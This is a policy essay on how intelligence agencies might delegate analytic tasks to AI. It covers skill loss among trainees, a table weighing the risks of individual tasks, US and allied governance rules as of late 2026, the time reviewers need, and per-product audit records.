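Unlike experienced analysts, new ones still have to acquire their skills, and they have traditionally done so through routine work. On the gas desk, a beginner translates the ministry's notices, keeps a chronology and checks quotations against cables. After a year she knows that the compressor station closes every October, so she does not mistake a closure before a crisis for a political signal. AI can do each of these chores faster than she can, so it is sensible for a manager to hand over any one of them, but together those decisions take away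 the work she learns from.

Experiments on learners suggest that relying on AI can leave people with weaker skills when they have to work without it. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of answers, did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

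The pattern also appears among adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The group with AI was not reliably faster either. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who mostly had it write the code.

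Both experiments were short, and they tested mathematics and programming, where a teacher can mark answers right or wrong the same day. They still apply reasonably well to analysts in one respect, because people learn all of these jobs partly by struggling with material before seeing how somebody else handled it. A trainee could write her own summary of the night's cables before reading the model's version, then critique it. She might learn faster than her predecessors, because few supervisors have time to discuss every summary. The agency would have to accept that she will be slower than the software for a year or two.

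If an agency does not teach recruits to work without AI, the effects will take a long time to show, because veterans will keep catching mistakes that their younger colleagues miss. Suppose 8 per cent of its analysts leave each year and new recruits replace them. If people of all ages leave at the same rate, about 43 per cent of the staff after ten years will have learned the job before AI. If only the older ones leave, the share will be 20 per cent. The agency will have lost most of its ability to work by hand, even if no individual analyst has forgotten how.

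The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellites made it seem unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. It could get help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. An intelligence service that lost its analytical skills by relying on AI would have to relearn them from its retired analysts, or from an ally that had adopted AI more slowly.

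## Which tasks to delegate and under what rules

An intelligence service has to decide task by task what to delegate to AI. It will lose skills it may need in an outage if it delegates everything AI can do faster, but without any delegation most of its intercepts will go unread. The decision should depend mainly on whether someone can check the output, whether the service can undo a mistake, how much secret information the AI system needs, and whether anyone is likely to be deceiving that system.

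### Four tasks compared

| Task | Can someone check it? | Can the service undo a mistake? | How much secret information does it need? | Is deception likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a public speech | Yes, against the recording | Usually, with a correction | Almost none, though the choice of speech hints at the service's interests | Seldom; the speaker may lie, but the translator only has to render the lie correctly |
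| Summarising secret cables | Partly; a missing cable is hard to notice | Yes, until somebody acts on the summary | All the cables, perhaps from several compartments | Yes, through forged documents and sources who invent reports |
| Drafting a key judgement | Only against the evidence, until events settle it | With difficulty, once a policymaker has read it | The main points of everything on the subject | Yes; this is the sentence an adversary most wants to change |
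| Messaging a source | The words, yes; their effect on him, no | Seldom | His identity and circumstances | Yes; somebody else may be writing his replies |

Translating a speech is the easiest of these tasks to hand over, but mistakes can still matter. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev's interpreter translated one of his remarks to Western diplomats as "We will bury you". Many people took this as a threat, although the Russian can also mean that communism would outlive capitalism. People could argue about the translation because the original words were public, but a policymaker who reads a summary of secret cables usually can't see the originals.

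Managers have nevertheless treated summarising as a safe place to start. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint paper by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. SCSP and ASPI thought this too cautious because future systems could do far more. But summarising secret cables may need tighter limits than those managers set. A service can reasonably let AI do it only with permission checks and a list of the cables the AI left out.

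An analyst should write a key judgement herself before having AI look for evidence against it. AI can suggest wording for a message to a source, but the case officer should decide what to send.

One bad property can be enough to decide whether to delegate a task, so adding up the columns to get a score would be a mistake. Suppose a message tells the energy ministry official to stay away from tomorrow's meeting. It is a dozen words long, so the case officer can check it in seconds, and it contains almost nothing secret. But if it goes to the wrong account, nobody can call it back.

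Sorting tasks by their place in the intelligence cycle doesn't help much either. Martin divides a service's work into sensing, which means collecting information, and sense-making, which means processing it for people who cannot do so firsthand. If machines did the sensing and people the sense-making, machines would message sources, which is the riskiest task in the table, and people would translate, which is the safest. Martin's idea of intelligence as delegation is more useful for deciding what to tell the policymaker. If officers pass some of her work to a model, she can't judge how far to trust the result unless they tell her.

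### American rules in December 2026

American agencies had fairly detailed rules until the middle of 2026. In October 2024, President Biden signed the memorandum NSM-25, published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for risky ones. Agencies could not, for example, circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without a warning that let readers recognise it.

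President Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum outdated and a burden on adoption.

NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers and test what they buy. They must also ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a system they depend on. Agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but has no rule on how AI may draft an assessment or talk to a source.

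*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the campaign group EPIC, objects that agencies get little information on how to protect people's rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. It calls the new testing standard precise, but asks whether the AI company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use.

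NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. They do not seem to have published the policy, though agencies may be following an internal version.

For daily work the most important document is therefore probably ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that covers all the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed it three days before the Biden administration ended. The Trump administration later made technical amendments to fit its executive orders on diversity and gender, and did not withdraw it. The directive sets these duties, among others:

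- Staff remain accountable for analysis they do with AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings.
- Agencies inform recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it.
- Agencies audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a central register.
- Each agency decides whether a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output normally takes the strictest markings of all that data.
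- Agencies give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

The directive does not define "substantially influenced". If an analyst uses AI to choose 12 of 60 cables and then writes every word herself, she could argue either way about whether to disclose this to her readers. By Graves's reasoning, using AI to choose the cables is enough to require disclosure.

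It is also unclear which risk rules Directive 505 now imposes. The directive requires a common risk framework that includes, at a minimum, the October 2024 restrictions and safeguards, which the president has since cancelled. The directive itself probably remains in force, because it rests on statutes and an older executive order. But an agency could read the reference to the cancelled safeguards as keeping them in force or as having no effect. Even under the original text, agencies could waive the minimum safeguards if they reported the waiver within three days.

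The directive mostly exempts free public tools that agencies have not modified, so an officer who asks a free chatbot an unclassified question has few duties under it. It also binds only intelligence agencies. The analyst in the Chinese ship case worked for a special operations command, so the labelling rule may not have applied to that report.

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress added some duties through the intelligence title of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Agency heads must track how well their AI performs. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", and AI policies must, as far as possible, cover public models running on classified networks. The act also requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from their national security systems, with exceptions for research and national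 security.

The act gives machine translation and object detection or recognition as examples of uses to test. Somebody can check the answers in these tasks. The act does not name summaries or key judgements, for which a test would be harder to design.

Congress was still considering further rules in early December. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would write Directive 203 into law and require a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. The bill would also require guidance on AI agents and a review of the controls on what they can access. Agencies would have to report novel uses of AI to Congress before deploying them. The House version would establish a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT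 featured in House intel bill* (2026), although Directive 505 already calls for one.

The part about agents may be the most urgent, because the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* cites a Pentagon information centre that knew of no official guidance specific to agents. The rules could also change again soon. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is leading a task force that has 120 days from October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

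### Allied rules and guidance

Some allied rules on AI do not cover the intelligence services. Australia's policy on responsible AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires departments to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. The policy exempts the national intelligence community, whose members may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security.

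In Britain, GCHQ set out its principles on fairness, accountability and privacy in *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021), a public statement of intent that does not specify how an officer should check a draft. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, is more practical. It makes a non-binding recommendation to give decision-makers a short expert briefing before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence.

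The NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand have also issued joint guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). An agency could follow all of it and still send out an assessment that nobody had checked against the cables.

### When approval is real

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the 2010s through the debate on autonomous weapons. SCSP uses it to mean that people should have the final say on recruitment, tasking and serious risks. It argues that an accountable person "must be able to exercise final judgment" at every critical juncture.

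The phrase "be able to" is weak because an officer who has an approval button but no time to read is, in a sense, able to refuse. SCSP's list of junctures is open-ended, but it does not mention the first approach to a source. Elsewhere, SCSP assigns "initial outreach" to AI, even though a first approach can already endanger an official.

NSPM-11 sets a looser standard, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That suits a translation service, where an editor can correct a mistake the next day, but not a message to a source, where a correction may come too late.

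The simplest test of whether human approval is a real check is whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose an office produces 400 AI outputs a day and each needs 15 minutes of review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, or more than twelve people working eight-hour days without a break. A single reviewer would have 72 seconds for each output. Even 15 minutes is only enough to read three cables at five minutes each.

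The reviewer also needs the original cables and the freedom to refuse a draft. She will seldom refuse one if that means the policymaker gets nothing that morning. The office can make refusing easier by agreeing beforehand on what happens when she does, such as sending the brief without the disputed item.

An agency can test how well reviewers catch flaws by planting flawed drafts among the real ones and intercepting any that are approved before they leave the office. A reviewer who catches nine in ten flawed drafts has only about a 4 per cent chance of missing five or more out of 20. If she does miss that many, her signature is weak evidence that a draft is sound. Her workload may be the cause, so the agency should halve it and repeat the test before drawing conclusions about her.

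Without such tests, a rule that holds staff accountable can become unfair. SCSP worries that nobody will be clearly responsible when an operation goes wrong, but an officer can also be blamed for an error she had 72 seconds to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

### A record for each product

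Directive 505 requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A standard record attached to every AI-assisted product would make this requirement more specific. For the gas assessment, the record might look like this.

| Entry | In the gas case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and instructions | The spring version, with the desk's usual instructions | Finding every paper that a faulty version affected |
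| Searches and documents retrieved | 20 searches, which returned 60 documents | Running the same searches again |
| Documents retrieved but not used | 48, including the pipeline maintenance schedule | Checking for missing evidence |
| Human changes | The analyst lowered the chance of a cut from 75 to 65 per cent and restored "his minister told him" | Seeing what the reviewer changed, and why |
| Later users | Two papers, one briefing and an allied service | Sending a correction |

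Ordinary references lack the third entry. It is also incomplete, because any document the search missed will not be among the 48. The record therefore needs the search terms and the date, so that a colleague can try different terms on the same files.

The fourth entry requires the agency to keep the model's draft with the final text. If an analyst changes nothing in 95 drafts out of 100, the model may be very good or she may have stopped reading. Planting errors in some drafts can help the agency tell which.

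Software can fill in most of the record. The analyst only has to explain changes to the key judgement, which should take a minute or two. The last entry is the hardest to keep up to date, because people also repeat judgements aloud, but it can at least show who to call first.

The Cipher Brief goes further and proposes replacing the finished paper with the analyst's log. Policymakers could then search the hypotheses she considered and the weight she gave each source. This would answer many of their questions, but a log of the gas case would show which compartments the evidence came from and how heavily it relied on one official. It is safer to give most readers the paper and keep the log inside the agency. The log should refer to cables by number and carry markings at least as strict as theirs.

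### Whether the rules cancel the gain in speed

Ratcliffe said in June, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Someone who agrees with him could object that twelve reviewers and a record for every product would bring back the delays that AI was supposed to remove, and that a warning about the gas cut is worth little after the cut has happened.

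The objection matters less when the work takes longer by hand. If each of the 400 outputs takes 45 minutes to write, writing them all without AI takes 300 hours. Reviewing AI versions for 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, so the office saves two-thirds of the time. But if a linguist can translate a short notice in ten minutes, a 15-minute review takes longer than translating it herself. Requiring the same check for every output would therefore waste the most time on the simplest tasks.

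An agency can match the check to the consequences of a mistake instead. The 400 outputs might divide as follows.

| Output | Number a day | Check | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of public material | 300 | 15 minutes on one in 20 | 3.75 |
| Summaries of secret cables for use within the desk | 80 | 15 minutes on one in four | 5 |
| Drafts containing a key judgement | 18 | One hour on each | 18 |
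| Messages to sources | 2 | One hour each from two people | 4 |

The total is about 31 hours, which is work for four people instead of more than twelve. Each key judgement gets four times as much attention as under the uniform rule. The numbers are invented, and an agency would have to adjust them to its own error rates, but the saving comes from most outputs being routine.

Checking only a sample of routine translations lets more errors through. If three of a day's 300 translations are wrong, a sample of 15 has about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over 20 working days, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. Sampling will therefore usually reveal within a month that the translator is making mistakes, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular one.

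A harmless output can also become important later. If a translation that nobody checked on Monday becomes the main evidence for a key judgement on Thursday, it needs the stricter check. The record of who later uses each output can trigger this check automatically. In the ship case, this rule would have required someone to go back to the manifest as soon as commanders began planning to board, before any aircraft took off.

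Adversaries can also exploit the tiers. A ministry that learns which material gets the lightest check will put its lies there, so reviewers should choose their samples at random and occasionally give a routine item the full hour.

Sometimes even an hour is too long to wait for review. If an intercept suggests that gas supplies will stop tonight, the agency can send the draft at once, labelled as unreviewed, and review it while the policymaker reads. She can then decide whether to telephone the neighbour's government now or wait for the review. Software should attach the label to the key judgement, because a label at the top of the page will probably be lost when someone summarises the report.
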